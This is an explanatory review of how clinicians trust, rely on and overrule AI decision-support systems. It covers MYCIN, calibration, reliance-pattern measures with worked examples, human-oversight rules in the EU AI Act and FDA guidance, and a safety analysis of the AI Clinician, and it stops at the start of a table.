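# Trust and agreement between clinicians and AI systems in shared medical decisions

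## How clinicians and AI systems decide together

Clinical decision support is software that gives doctors, nurses and other clinicians advice about a particular patient, such as what the illness might be, how likely the patient is to get worse, or which drug to give. Much of that software now uses artificial intelligence, which here mostly means programs that learned their task from past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote down. The clinician makes the final decision, but both the clinician and the AI can be wrong. Safety therefore depends on clinicians following the AI when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong, usually without knowing at the time which it is.

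Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI, 88 of them about interpreting images and other diagnostic tests. They describe three broad arrangements, in which the AI acts as an assistant or second reader, sorts a queue of patients and passes some cases to humans, or drafts something that a human checks and signs. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)*, reproduce a ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978. At level 1 the computer gives no help, and at level 10 it acts alone and ignores the human. Medical advice from AI is mostly around level 4, where the computer suggests one option and a person decides what to do.

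### One decision, step by step

Suppose a man arrives at an emergency department with a fever and a cough, and the physician orders a chest X-ray. The hospital's AI software labels the image as pneumonia, with a score of 0.83. The physician sees a faint shadow in the same image and thinks it is due to heart failure. The man has had heart failure for years, but the software uses only the image, not his medical history.

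The clinician now has two readings to compare and must choose between antibiotics, no antibiotics, and another test first. A laboratory culture may settle the matter a few days later, but often she hears nothing more. The patient recovers at home, as he might have done whatever she chose, or he gets worse and goes to a different hospital. A clinician who rarely learns how her cases ended has little evidence for judging how reliable the software is.

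The physician's trust in the AI is easy to confuse with her following its advice, her agreeing with it, or the advice being correct. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on the AI's advice. Following the advice is an action, and she can do it without much trust, perhaps because she worries about having to justify an override. If she saw pneumonia herself before she looked at the screen, she agrees with the AI but has not followed it. Whether the man has pneumonia does not depend on whether she trusts, follows or agrees with the AI.

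### What the AI returns

The X-ray software in the example is a classifier, a program that assigns each case to one of a fixed set of categories. To train it, developers run many labelled images through it and adjust its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs mostly match the labels. For a new image, it computes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each category. A threshold then turns the score into an answer. With a threshold of 0.5, a pneumonia score of 0.3 gives the answer "no pneumonia". A hospital that fears missed cases could set the threshold at 0.2, which would change the answer for the same image to "pneumonia" but would also produce more false alarms.

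A score of 0.83 corresponds to an 83% chance of pneumonia only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 83 of every 100 patients with that score have pneumonia. Training does not guarantee good calibration.

A risk score estimates the chance of an event, such as a cardiac arrest in the next two days, from entries in the patient's record. The simplest kind multiplies each entry (age, pulse, a blood result) by a weight, adds everything up into a sum *s*, and converts the sum into a probability *p*:

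*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A sum of 0 gives a risk of 50%, a sum of −2 gives about 12% and a sum of 2 gives about 88%. If a patient with a 12% risk has the arrest, that does not make the score wrong, because a 12% risk means that about one in eight such patients will have one. Checking whether a risk score is any good requires a group of patients, which is awkward for a clinician treating one.

Developers train a language model on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model produces prose, which can include a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan, and reasons for both. The probabilities it computes are for the next fragment of text, not for a disease. If a user asks how sure it is and the reply is "90%", the model generated that figure the same way as the rest of the answer.

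People often call such systems black boxes, meaning that anyone can see the inputs and outputs but nobody can follow the steps between them as a line of reasoning. Even if a company published every number inside its classifier, a radiologist would not learn from them why this shadow scored 0.83. The simple weighted sum above is not a black box, because a clinician can see which entry pushed the total up.

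### How a study establishes the correct answer

To count errors, researchers compare decisions with a reference standard, also called a gold standard. For a suspected tumour, this may be a biopsy. Where no such test exists, researchers often ask a panel of experts and count a decision as correct if it matches the panel's judgment.

MYCIN was a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics for serious infections. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, the treatment the patient had actually received, and one each from seven Stanford physicians and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced some of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions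 acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the five faculty specialists among the physicians.

Yu and colleagues also checked each prescription against the microbe that doctors eventually identified, and found that MYCIN's advice would have covered every treatable infection. Yet in one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN's effective recommendation of penicillin alone failed to win a majority of the eight raters. Four prescribed the same, while the other four wanted a second drug as well and marked the recommendation unacceptable. Checking against the microbe is also an imperfect test, because a doctor can cover nearly any infection by prescribing several broad drugs at once. The physicians who had treated these patients did something similar, giving two or three drugs in eight cases when one or none would have sufficed in six of them. Ten cases are too few to rank MYCIN against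 specialists with any confidence, and more cases would not settle what counts as a correct prescription.

### Human-first and AI-first

In human-first work, the clinician records a judgement before seeing the AI's advice, while in AI-first work the advice is available from the start. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues, 2025) describes the typical study as one in which the clinician reviews a case, sometimes gives an initial assessment, and then decides with the AI's prediction in view. If a physician writes "heart failure" as her initial assessment, sees "pneumonia, 0.83" and changes her answer, the change is on record. If she sees the AI's output first and writes "pneumonia", nobody can tell whether she followed the software or would have made that diagnosis anyway.

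Hospitals do not always work in either of these ways. Sivaraman and colleagues point out that a deployed system may be a bedside alert or a triage tool. They also note that advice clinicians took seriously in a study may be unnecessary on the ward, for instance if it appears after they have entered the order.

### Why the AI's accuracy is not enough

Imagine 100 patients, each with or without a disease, and a clinician and an AI who judge them separately. The clinician is right about 80 and the AI about 90. Their answers might fall out like this:

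| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 74 | 6 |
| Clinician wrong | 16 | 4 |

The clinician and the AI disagree about 22 patients. If the clinician always ends up on the correct side of a disagreement after seeing the AI's answer, the pair gets 96 patients right, which is better than either alone (researchers call this complementarity). If she always ends up on the wrong side, the pair gets 74 right, which is worse than either alone. If she always follows the AI, the pair gets 90 right. The AI's accuracy is the same in all three cases, and only the clinician's decisions about when to follow it differ. The 4 patients both get wrong are a separate concern, because there is no disagreement to prompt a second look.

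The AI and the clinician often have different jobs, but this arithmetic still assumes they have the same one. As Sivaraman and colleagues note, a wrong diagnosis from an AI might still lead a clinician to order a test or an early follow-up that helps the patient, and a study that scores only the diagnosis would count it as purely harmful.

Decades ago, Shortliffe and Clancey wrote in *Anticipating the Second Decade* that the builders of a medical advice system should show that it is needed, performs at an expert level, is usable, is accepted by physicians, changes how they manage patients, improves patient outcomes, and is worth the cost. Most systems at the time had evidence only on expert-level performance. The gap has since narrowed, but Strong and colleagues found that studies still mostly use short-term measures of task performance. Of 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning,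 four measured patient outcomes.

MYCIN gave accurate advice, but physicians never used the system routinely. Its developers explain in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they expected doctors to reject it because most were satisfied with their own choice of antibiotics, and because a consultation meant finding a terminal, typing in laboratory results that other computers already held, and waiting, in some cases for 30 minutes or an hour in total.

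### MYCIN and the demand for reasons

MYCIN could explain its advice. It used several hundred if-then rules from experts and worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying a microbe, to the facts it needed, asking the physician questions along the way. Explanation began as a debugging aid. The developers recall in *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* that Edward Shortliffe added a command to display the rule in use, and that the group then realised the same rule, in English, would partly justify the question to a physician. A 1973 essay by Anthony Gorry, who had worked on a kidney-disease program at MIT, encouraged them to develop this further. Gorry argued that experts could use and improve such a program only if it could give reasons in terms they understood.

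*Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) reproduces a session in which a physician questions MYCIN's reasoning. The program prompts the physician to say whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN then displays the rule it is trying to apply. It has already established that the microbe is gram-negative (a staining result), rod-shaped, and able to grow with or without oxygen. According to the rule, if the infection was also acquired outside the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that the microbe belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows why the program is trying to identify the family, and typing HOW shows where a fact came from. For the staining result, the answer is that the physician entered it earlier.

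These explanations were faithful, in that they showed the rules that had produced the output, but they explained rather little. Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, gives the example of a rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The drug builds up in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but MYCIN could only cite the rule because this reason was nowhere in the program. The weights were also less clear than they looked. In rules about causes, Clancey writes, they combined the strength of the evidence with how important it was to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a physician who took 0.8 for a probability would have misread it.

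Surveys from the late 1960s and the 1970s found that physicians had mixed but mostly supportive views of computers in medicine generally, but did not cover what an advice system must be able to do. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 physicians to rate 15 possible requirements for such a system from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). The physicians rated the ability to explain decisions highest, at 1.42, and rated never making an incorrect diagnosis at −0.45. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that physicians would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate it was.

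There are reasons to be careful with this result. Of the 146 physicians, 85 had signed up for a course on medical computing at Stanford, and the other 61 were the 41% who replied to a mailing to Stanford faculty and affiliated doctors nearby. More importantly, the survey measured what physicians said they wanted, not whether explanations would help them decide well. The developers admit in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* that they relied on intuition on this point, because proof would have required controlled studies in a working clinic.

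### From explanation to better decisions

The intuition has lasted, and its usual form today is that explanations help clinicians understand the AI, that this understanding leads to appropriate trust, meaning trust that matches the AI's reliability, and that appropriate trust leads to better decisions.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* contains an early claim that people who understand how a system reached its conclusions on several test cases, and find the process reasonable, will be more likely to trust its conclusions on new ones. The developers list this under acceptance and persuasion, and they don't claim that it helps people judge when to trust the system. If the next conclusion is wrong, a clinician who trusts the system more may be more likely to accept it, which could harm the patient.

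*Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) presents the hypothesis that good explanations let users form a good mental model, roughly a working idea of what the system does, which in turn lets them develop appropriate trust and perform well. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) describes the model used in an explainable-AI programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which better mental models and better performance produce the trust. The order matters because if good performance comes first, trust may be a by-product of it, and a study that finds higher trust has not yet shown that decisions are better.

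*A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that total trust is appropriate only if a model is always right, and that an explanation method could increase users' trust while making it less appropriate.

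## Trust, reliance and when they are appropriate

Researchers need separate terms for a clinician's attitude toward an AI, the quality of the AI, and what the clinician does with its advice, so that they can judge whether trust fits the AI's reliability. They took most of these terms from studies of automation in cockpits, ships and factories.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could lose something. Other writers had called trust a belief, an intention or an action. Lee and See place these in a sequence in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

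A physician may trust X-ray software because she believes it rarely misses pneumonia, and intend to check its output for every patient tonight. Then three ambulances arrive at once, and she reads the images without it because opening the software takes two minutes. A junior doctor who has little trust in the software may still follow it because he has even less confidence in his own reading of chest X-rays.

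Reliance is the behaviour of letting an AI's advice settle or change a clinical decision. Most studies of AI advice count following a recommendation as reliance, but Browne, Bakker and colleagues, in *Trust in Clinical AI* (2022), use "reliance" for asking a system for a recommendation and "compliance" for following it. They also warn against inferring trust from one particular behaviour.

Trustworthiness is a property of the AI. Lee and See use the word to mean the automation's capability, which they say people judge by its performance so far, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers intended. A good record is only part of this, since software that has done very well on adults may be a poor choice for a newborn if its designers didn't build it for newborns. *Not someone, but something* (Beger, 2025), an opinion paper on medical AI, argues that the important question is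 whether an AI's design deserves trust.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use means voluntarily switching automation on or off, misuse means relying on it too much, and disuse means neglecting it. Abuse means that designers and managers automate a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform. Lee and See give an example of misuse in which the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

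According to Parasuraman and Riley, false alarms are a common cause of disuse, often because designers set the alarm without considering how rare the condition is. Suppose one patient in 100 has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and an alarm is right for 90% of patients who have it and 90% of those who don't. Among 1,000 patients, the alarm sounds for 9 of the 10 with sepsis and for 99 of the 990 without, so only one alarm in twelve is real. A nurse who starts to ignore it may miss a patient with sepsis, but she is right that most of the alarms are false.

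When an AI advises on a decision, over-reliance means following advice that is wrong and under-reliance means rejecting advice that is right. Both terms describe what happened in a particular case, whereas automation bias is a tendency that can lead to over-reliance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describe it as deferring to a system's output even when contradictory evidence is available. If software wrongly labels a shadow as pneumonia and nothing in the image or the notes suggests otherwise, a physician who accepts the label has over-relied on the software without showing automation bias. If the notes record years of heart failure and she disregards them because of the label, automation bias is a fair description. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, a reluctance to take advice from an algorithm,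 which Browne and colleagues connect with too little trust.

### Fitting the average and fitting the case

The sepsis alarm is right for 900 of the 1,000 patients, an overall accuracy of 90%. It is right about 8% of the time when it sounds and more than 99% of the time when it stays silent. A nurse who knew only the overall figure and gave every output 90% trust would trust the alarm the right amount on average, but far too much whenever it sounded.

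Trust can match a system's overall capability and still have what Lee and See call poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability make little difference to how much a person trusts the system. It can also lack what they call specificity, meaning that it doesn't vary with the task or the circumstances. A radiologist with highly specific trust might rely on a program to detect pneumonia but not rib fractures, and might rely on it less when a patient could not lie still for the image.

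For the same reason, following an AI as often as it is right does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose a clinician knows that an AI is right in 90% of yes-or-no cases and therefore follows it in 90 cases out of 100. If the ten answers she rejects are the ten the AI got wrong, she gets all 100 cases right. If she picks the ten at random, she will on average reject nine right answers and one wrong one, and get 82 cases right. If the AI was right in all ten, she gets 80. Always following the AI would have given her 90, so she does better by overruling it only if more than five of her ten rejections are AI errors.

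*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates two kinds of loss from using AI advice badly. "Reliance loss" comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and "discrimination loss" comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI should be followed from cases where it should not. In a reanalysis of a non-medical experiment by Bansal and colleagues, discrimination loss made up most of the total. Telling those participants how accurate the AI was overall would at best have eliminated the reliance loss, which was smaller.

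### The eight reliance patterns

In human-first work there are three answers to check against the reference standard: the clinician's initial answer, the AI's advice, and the clinician's final answer. Each can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call them reliance patterns and name them as follows:

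| Clinician at first | AI | Final decision | Name of the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | beneficial under-reliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | beneficial over-reliance |
| right | wrong | wrong | detrimental over-reliance |
| right | wrong | right | beneficial self-reliance |
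| right | right | wrong | detrimental under-reliance |
| right | right | right | beneficial reliance |

Some of the names are unfortunate. "Beneficial over-reliance", for example, describes a clinician accepting a correction she needed, which most people would call sensible. Two of the patterns are also rather strange in yes-or-no cases, because the clinician has to change her answer after the AI has given the same one. But in a study of spinal X-rays that Campagner and colleagues include, orthopaedists did this in 26 of 288 decisions, and 16 of those changes were for the worse.

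The most informative patterns are the four in which the clinician and the AI start out on opposite sides. Two measures use only these:

- **Share of right advice accepted:** of the cases in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the proportion in which the clinician ended up right.
- **Share of wrong advice resisted:** of the cases in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the proportion in which the clinician stayed right.

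Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Ten used the first measure, called "relative AI reliance", and nine used the second, called "relative self-reliance". Raees and Papangelis trace both to work by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023. Both measures require the clinician's initial answer, so researchers cannot calculate them in studies where the clinician sees the AI's answer first.

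### A worked example

Suppose a clinician and an AI judge 100 yes-or-no cases. Both are right in 65, only the AI is right in 20, only the clinician is right in 10, and neither is right in 5. The clinician gets 85 right if she always follows the AI, 75 if she always keeps her own answer, and 95 if she takes the correct side in every disagreement.

Now suppose she accepts 80% of the right advice and resists 60% of the wrong advice. She gets 16 of the 20 cases that only the AI got right and keeps 6 of the 10 that only she got right. With the 65 they both got right, her total is 87, which is 2 more than the AI's and 12 more than she would have scored alone.

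More generally, if *a* is the share of right advice she accepts and *r* is the share of wrong advice she resists, then

number right = 65 + 20*a* + 10*r*

If *a* is 0.5, she cannot beat the AI. Even if she resists every piece of wrong advice, she gets 65 + 10 + 10 = 85 cases right, the same as if she had always followed the AI. In these 100 cases, the AI could correct her twice as often as she could correct it, so always rejecting its advice would lead to more errors than always accepting it. With an AI less accurate than she is, the reverse would be true.

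She also cannot beat the AI by switching at random. If she gives way in a fraction *p* of the disagreements, without any idea who is right, she accepts a share *p* of the right advice and resists a share 1 − *p* of the wrong advice, so she scores 75 + 10*p*. Her highest possible score is 85, which she gets by always following the AI (*p* = 1) and which only matches the AI's own score. Her two shares add up to 100% whatever the value of *p*, as they do for any clinician who cannot tell right advice from wrong. The shares of the clinician who scored 87 add up to 140%, and the extra 40 points come from discrimination.

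### What clinicians did in seven studies

Campagner and colleagues give counts of the eight patterns for seven studies in which clinicians answered first, saw the AI's advice, and then made a final decision. The two shares are calculated from these counts. "Simulated" means the researchers imitated an AI instead of running a working one.

| Task | AI | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice resisted |
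|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 46 of 284 (16%) | 202 of 223 (91%) |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 71 of 173 (41%) | 71 of 83 (86%) |
| Spinal X-rays | real | 38 of 47 (81%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Endoscopy: bleeding risk | simulated | 376 of 1,025 (37%) | 410 of 485 (85%) |
| Endoscopy: bowel inflammation | simulated | 184 of 534 (34%) | 336 of 397 (85%) |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | simulated | 174 of 519 (34%) | 494 of 635 (78%) |
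| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | real | 827 of 1,078 (77%) | 954 of 1,494 (64%) |

In five of these studies, clinicians rejected most of the advice that would have corrected them, although discussions of medical AI focus mostly on over-reliance. The extreme case is the radiologists reading knee scans, who rejected a needed correction 238 times and abandoned a right answer because of wrong advice 21 times.

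They resisted 91% of the wrong advice, but they kept their own answer in 87% of all disagreements. Someone who kept their own answer that often at random would resist 87% of the wrong advice and accept 13% of the right advice, which is close to what happened. The orthopaedists reading spinal X-rays did much better. Their shares of wrong advice resisted and right advice accepted added up to 171%, compared with 100% for random choices, although this was based on fewer than 100 disagreements.

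Acceptance was highest in the two studies with a real AI, but this is weak evidence that using a real AI raised it, because the tasks and clinicians also differed. In all seven studies, clinicians gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Committing to an answer may make people reluctant to give it up, so the same clinicians might have deferred more if they had seen the advice first.

### Hard cases for the definitions

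Suppose the physician with the feverish patient writes "heart failure", sees "pneumonia, 0.83", and changes her answer because she admires the company that makes the software. The patient does have pneumonia, so her decision counts as right advice accepted. The same is true for a colleague who changed his answer because he went back to the image and saw what he had missed. But Raees and Papangelis use a definition of appropriate reliance, taken from Schemmer and colleagues, that requires the ability to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the distinction. The physician lacks that ability, though her colleague may have it.

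Over many cases, the two shares will usually show the problem, because she will accept the company's mistakes as readily as its successes. But she might instead trust the software only on images from the new scanner, just because she likes that scanner, and the software might happen to be more accurate on those images. Both shares would then look excellent until the hospital bought another scanner and her preference no longer matched the software's accuracy.

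Bad reasons can also go unnoticed when everyone agrees. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), which is about personal and moral advice, cites earlier research in which agreeing with an AI's conclusion made people scrutinize its reasoning less. A physician who already suspects pneumonia may not care that the software based its answer on an irrelevant mark at the edge of the X-ray.

A clinician can have good reason to follow an AI's advice that turns out to be wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish two standards for appropriate reliance that researchers often conflate. Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person accepts correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Under the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise.

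Fok and Weld prefer the strategy-graded standard. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time, is unsure about the case at hand, and has advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is obviously reasonable, but if this is the rare case in which it errs, the decision is inappropriate under the outcome-graded standard. They also imagine two identical loan applications for which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so under that standard relying on the AI was appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart. Such pairs are common in medicine, since two patients can have the same record and the same 12% risk of cardiac arrest, yet only one may go on to have an arrest that week.

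The strategy-graded standard seems right for judging a clinician's conduct, but its weakness is that the basis for the expectation has to be specified. If the expectation is based only on the overall records of the clinician and the AI, the clinician should always follow whichever has the better record, and the pair can never do better than the more accurate of the two. Fok and Weld therefore consider expectations that also account for the details of the case or the AI's answer. They give the example of photographers who use a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where they know it tends to go wrong. A clinician could likewise learn that an AI rarely raises a false alarm but often misses disease, and reserve her scrutiny for its negative results. In most hospitals, however, she would have to learn this from cases whose outcomes she seldom hears about.

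Judging reliance by outcomes has the advantage that researchers can count them. A single wrong outcome is weak evidence of whether the clinician behaved sensibly, but a long run of them is evidence about her strategy. It helps to use "over-reliance" to describe what happened in a case, without implying carelessness.

Even perfect outcome-graded reliance does not guarantee good decisions. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, Avery is 80% accurate alone and Blake is 50% accurate. Both use an AI that is only 10% accurate, but they can always tell when its answer is right. They accept its right answers and work out the other cases themselves. Avery's accuracy is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% and Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%, so patients would be better off with Avery even though both rely on the AI perfectly.

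### Questionnaires, agreement and switching

Researchers measure trust mostly by asking people about it. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, five used a trust-in-automation questionnaire and four used other ratings of perceived trust. To measure behaviour, eight reported how often people's decisions agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their initial answer after seeing its advice. These measures often give different results for the same people.

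*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares participants' self-reported reliance on an AI with how often they followed its recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so the questionnaire accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. People who said they relied on the AI tended to follow it more, but a hospital that surveyed its staff would learn only a limited amount about how often they follow its recommendations.

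Errors can widen the gap between trust and reliance. In an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues, which Fike and colleagues discuss, people's trust ratings fell after the AI made mistakes, but their reliance on it fell less. It is unclear how common this is, because Fike and colleagues looked at only six studies, few of which measured behaviour after an error. If it is common, a clinician could report healthy scepticism about an AI but keep following its advice.

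The mismatch between reported trust and reliance arises partly because questionnaires usually measure trust in the system as a whole, while clinicians rely on it one case at a time. Trust is also only one influence on their behaviour, alongside workload, confidence and the effort of using the system.

Agreement and switching rates have a different problem. They don't show whether the clinician or the AI was right. In the worked example, the clinician who scored 87 switched to the AI's answer 20 times, and her final answers agreed with the AI's in 90 cases. A clinician who switched in exactly the 20 cases where only the AI was right would have the same two rates but score 95. One who switched in 10 of those cases, and in all 10 where only her initial answer was right, would also have the same rates but score 75.

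Measures that take correctness into account can still give different results, depending on which cases they include. Ten of the 22 experiments used what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which compares the AI's advice with the final decision and disregards the initial answer. By that method, the clinician who scored 87 over-relied in 9 of the 15 cases where the AI was wrong, or 60%. These include 5 cases where she had made the same mistake before seeing any advice. A measure that counts only the cases where she was initially right gives 4 out of 10, or 40%. A reader comparing two papers could mistake this difference in method for a difference between clinicians.

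Combining responses to right and wrong advice in one score can also hide an increase in accepted AI errors. Suppose the same clinician becomes more deferential, accepting all of the right advice and resisting only 30% of the wrong advice. Her total rises from 87 to 88 because right advice is more common, but she also accepts 7 AI errors instead of 4 in cases she had judged correctly. If those errors are missed cancers, the higher score does not mean her decisions have improved.

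*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to the AI's advice raised a combined score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations did not measurably help participants catch errors. When the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people whose explanations included examples accepted more of the right advice than people whose explanations only listed features, but rejected less of the wrong advice than people who had no explanation. A combined score can hide such differences. Reporting the share of right advice accepted and the share of wrong advice rejected separately makes them visible and requires no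 extra data.

In 20 of the 22 experiments, the participants were lay people or crowd workers, which about half of the papers listed as a limitation. The definitions apply easily to clinicians, but the numerical results may not hold for them.

### Is reliance the right thing to measure?

Sivaraman and colleagues think that researchers on clinical AI pay too much attention to trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task, which they abbreviate to "TRAP". They object that experiments give the AI an unrealistic role and reduce the clinician's job to the AI's task. They also argue that reliance is often a matter of degree. Clinicians may follow only some parts of a recommendation, depending on how urgent the case is. If an AI proposes an antibiotic and a dose, and the physician prescribes the antibiotic at half the dose, a study that records only "accepted" or "rejected" would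 misdescribe her decision.

They add that an AI can be useful without changing a decision. Clinicians sometimes use an AI's explanation to talk a patient through a diagnosis or to justify a choice to colleagues. If the physician had already reached the right answer, they would show no reliance on the AI, and a study of reliance would find that it had contributed nothing.

Sivaraman and colleagues would keep these measures but suggest making the experiments more like clinical work, for example by having radiologists write their diagnosis in free text, as they would for a real patient, and by measuring how the AI affects the tasks that follow. They also caution that results for an AI in one role, such as an expert colleague, may not carry over to another, such as an alarm. Because their paper is a position paper that draws on earlier studies, their own and others', it does not show how often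 the usual measures lead researchers to misjudge a system.

The objection is strongest when reliance is used to decide whether an AI is worth having, because clinicians could rely on a system appropriately without it saving time or preventing harm. The objection is weaker when the question is safety and the task is a yes-or-no reading that a biopsy can later check. In that case, the share of wrong advice that clinicians resist is close to what a hospital needs to know, because the wrong advice they follow affects patients.

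## The clinician as a safety check on the AI

Developers cannot remove every error from a medical AI before hospitals start using it. The usual answer is that a clinician makes the final decision and will catch the errors that remain. If so, the AI is safe to use, and clinicians and patients have good reason to trust it. This argument needs four premises:

- Clinicians can tell wrong advice from right advice.
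- They have the time, information and authority to overrule advice they think is wrong.
- Seeing how patients fare corrects their trust, so they become warier of an AI that often errs.
- Their skill at checking lasts, even after years of working with AI.

If one premise fails, the check can protect far fewer patients even when the others hold. Suppose an AI gives dangerous advice for 50 of every 1,000 patients, and clinicians who check the advice catch 90% of the dangerous cases. If they check every time, the dangerous advice reaches 5 patients. If they only have time to check half the cases, it reaches about 28, even though they are just as good at spotting errors.

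Even if all four premises are true, the argument supports trust in the clinician and the AI working together. It gives the clinician no reason to trust the AI, because she is the one who has to catch its errors. For example, it doesn't justify a radiologist reading scans less carefully, since her reading is the check on the software.

### Human oversight in European and US rules

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, override the output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, hospitals must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence,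 training and authority.

The Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026), an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI covered by existing product-safety law, which includes medical devices.

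Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be designed so that people can oversee them, but it sets no minimum for how many errors the overseer must catch. A company can provide an override button and a warning about automation bias, and clinicians may still accept most of the AI's wrong advice.

In the United States, software can be exempt from medical-device regulation if clinicians can check its advice. Congress created this exemption in 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration's current guidance on it is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). This version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued on 6 January, according to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript.

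The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the FDA calls software "non-device" if it meets four conditions, and regulates the rest as devices. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with medical information, and it must support or advise a health professional. Fourth, according to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), it must be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them. The X-ray software that labelled the feverish patient's image would be a device however good its explanations were, because it analyses images.

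According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that software meet the fourth condition by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and by describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This information would help a physician notice when a patient falls outside the intended population, but it would help much less when the tool is wrong about a patient within it. The condition also concerns what the software is intended for, so a company could meet its wording without an experiment showing that clinicians catch the software's errors.

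*The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, from the consultancy Hardian Health, finds that the new guidance more explicitly permits software that gives a single recommendation. A physician who sees one option instead of three has to think of the alternatives herself, so the exemption now depends a little more on her skill.

### The safety analysis of the AI Clinician

The AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for intensive care patients with sepsis. Its developers used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded decisions which actions tend to lead to the highest reward, in this case survival 90 days after admission to intensive care. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023)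 reports that the training data came from 17,083 patients in Boston hospitals. The system divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states, and suggests a dose of fluid and of vasopressors.

Nobody has a reference standard for the doses of fluids and vasopressors that the AI Clinician recommends. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), which uses the system as its example, notes that doctors still debate the balance between the two treatments, although more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital. The developers therefore could not evaluate the system simply by counting its wrong recommendations.

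Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, looked for decisions that are dangerous by almost anyone's standard. They followed AMLAS, a safety-engineering method in which a team identifies hazards, turns them into requirements, tests the model against them, and revises the model. Using expert opinion and published research, they defined four hazards that involve too much or too little of either drug. They then counted how often clinicians had made these decisions in about 984,000 data points from the hospital records:

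| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians made it |
|---|---|---|
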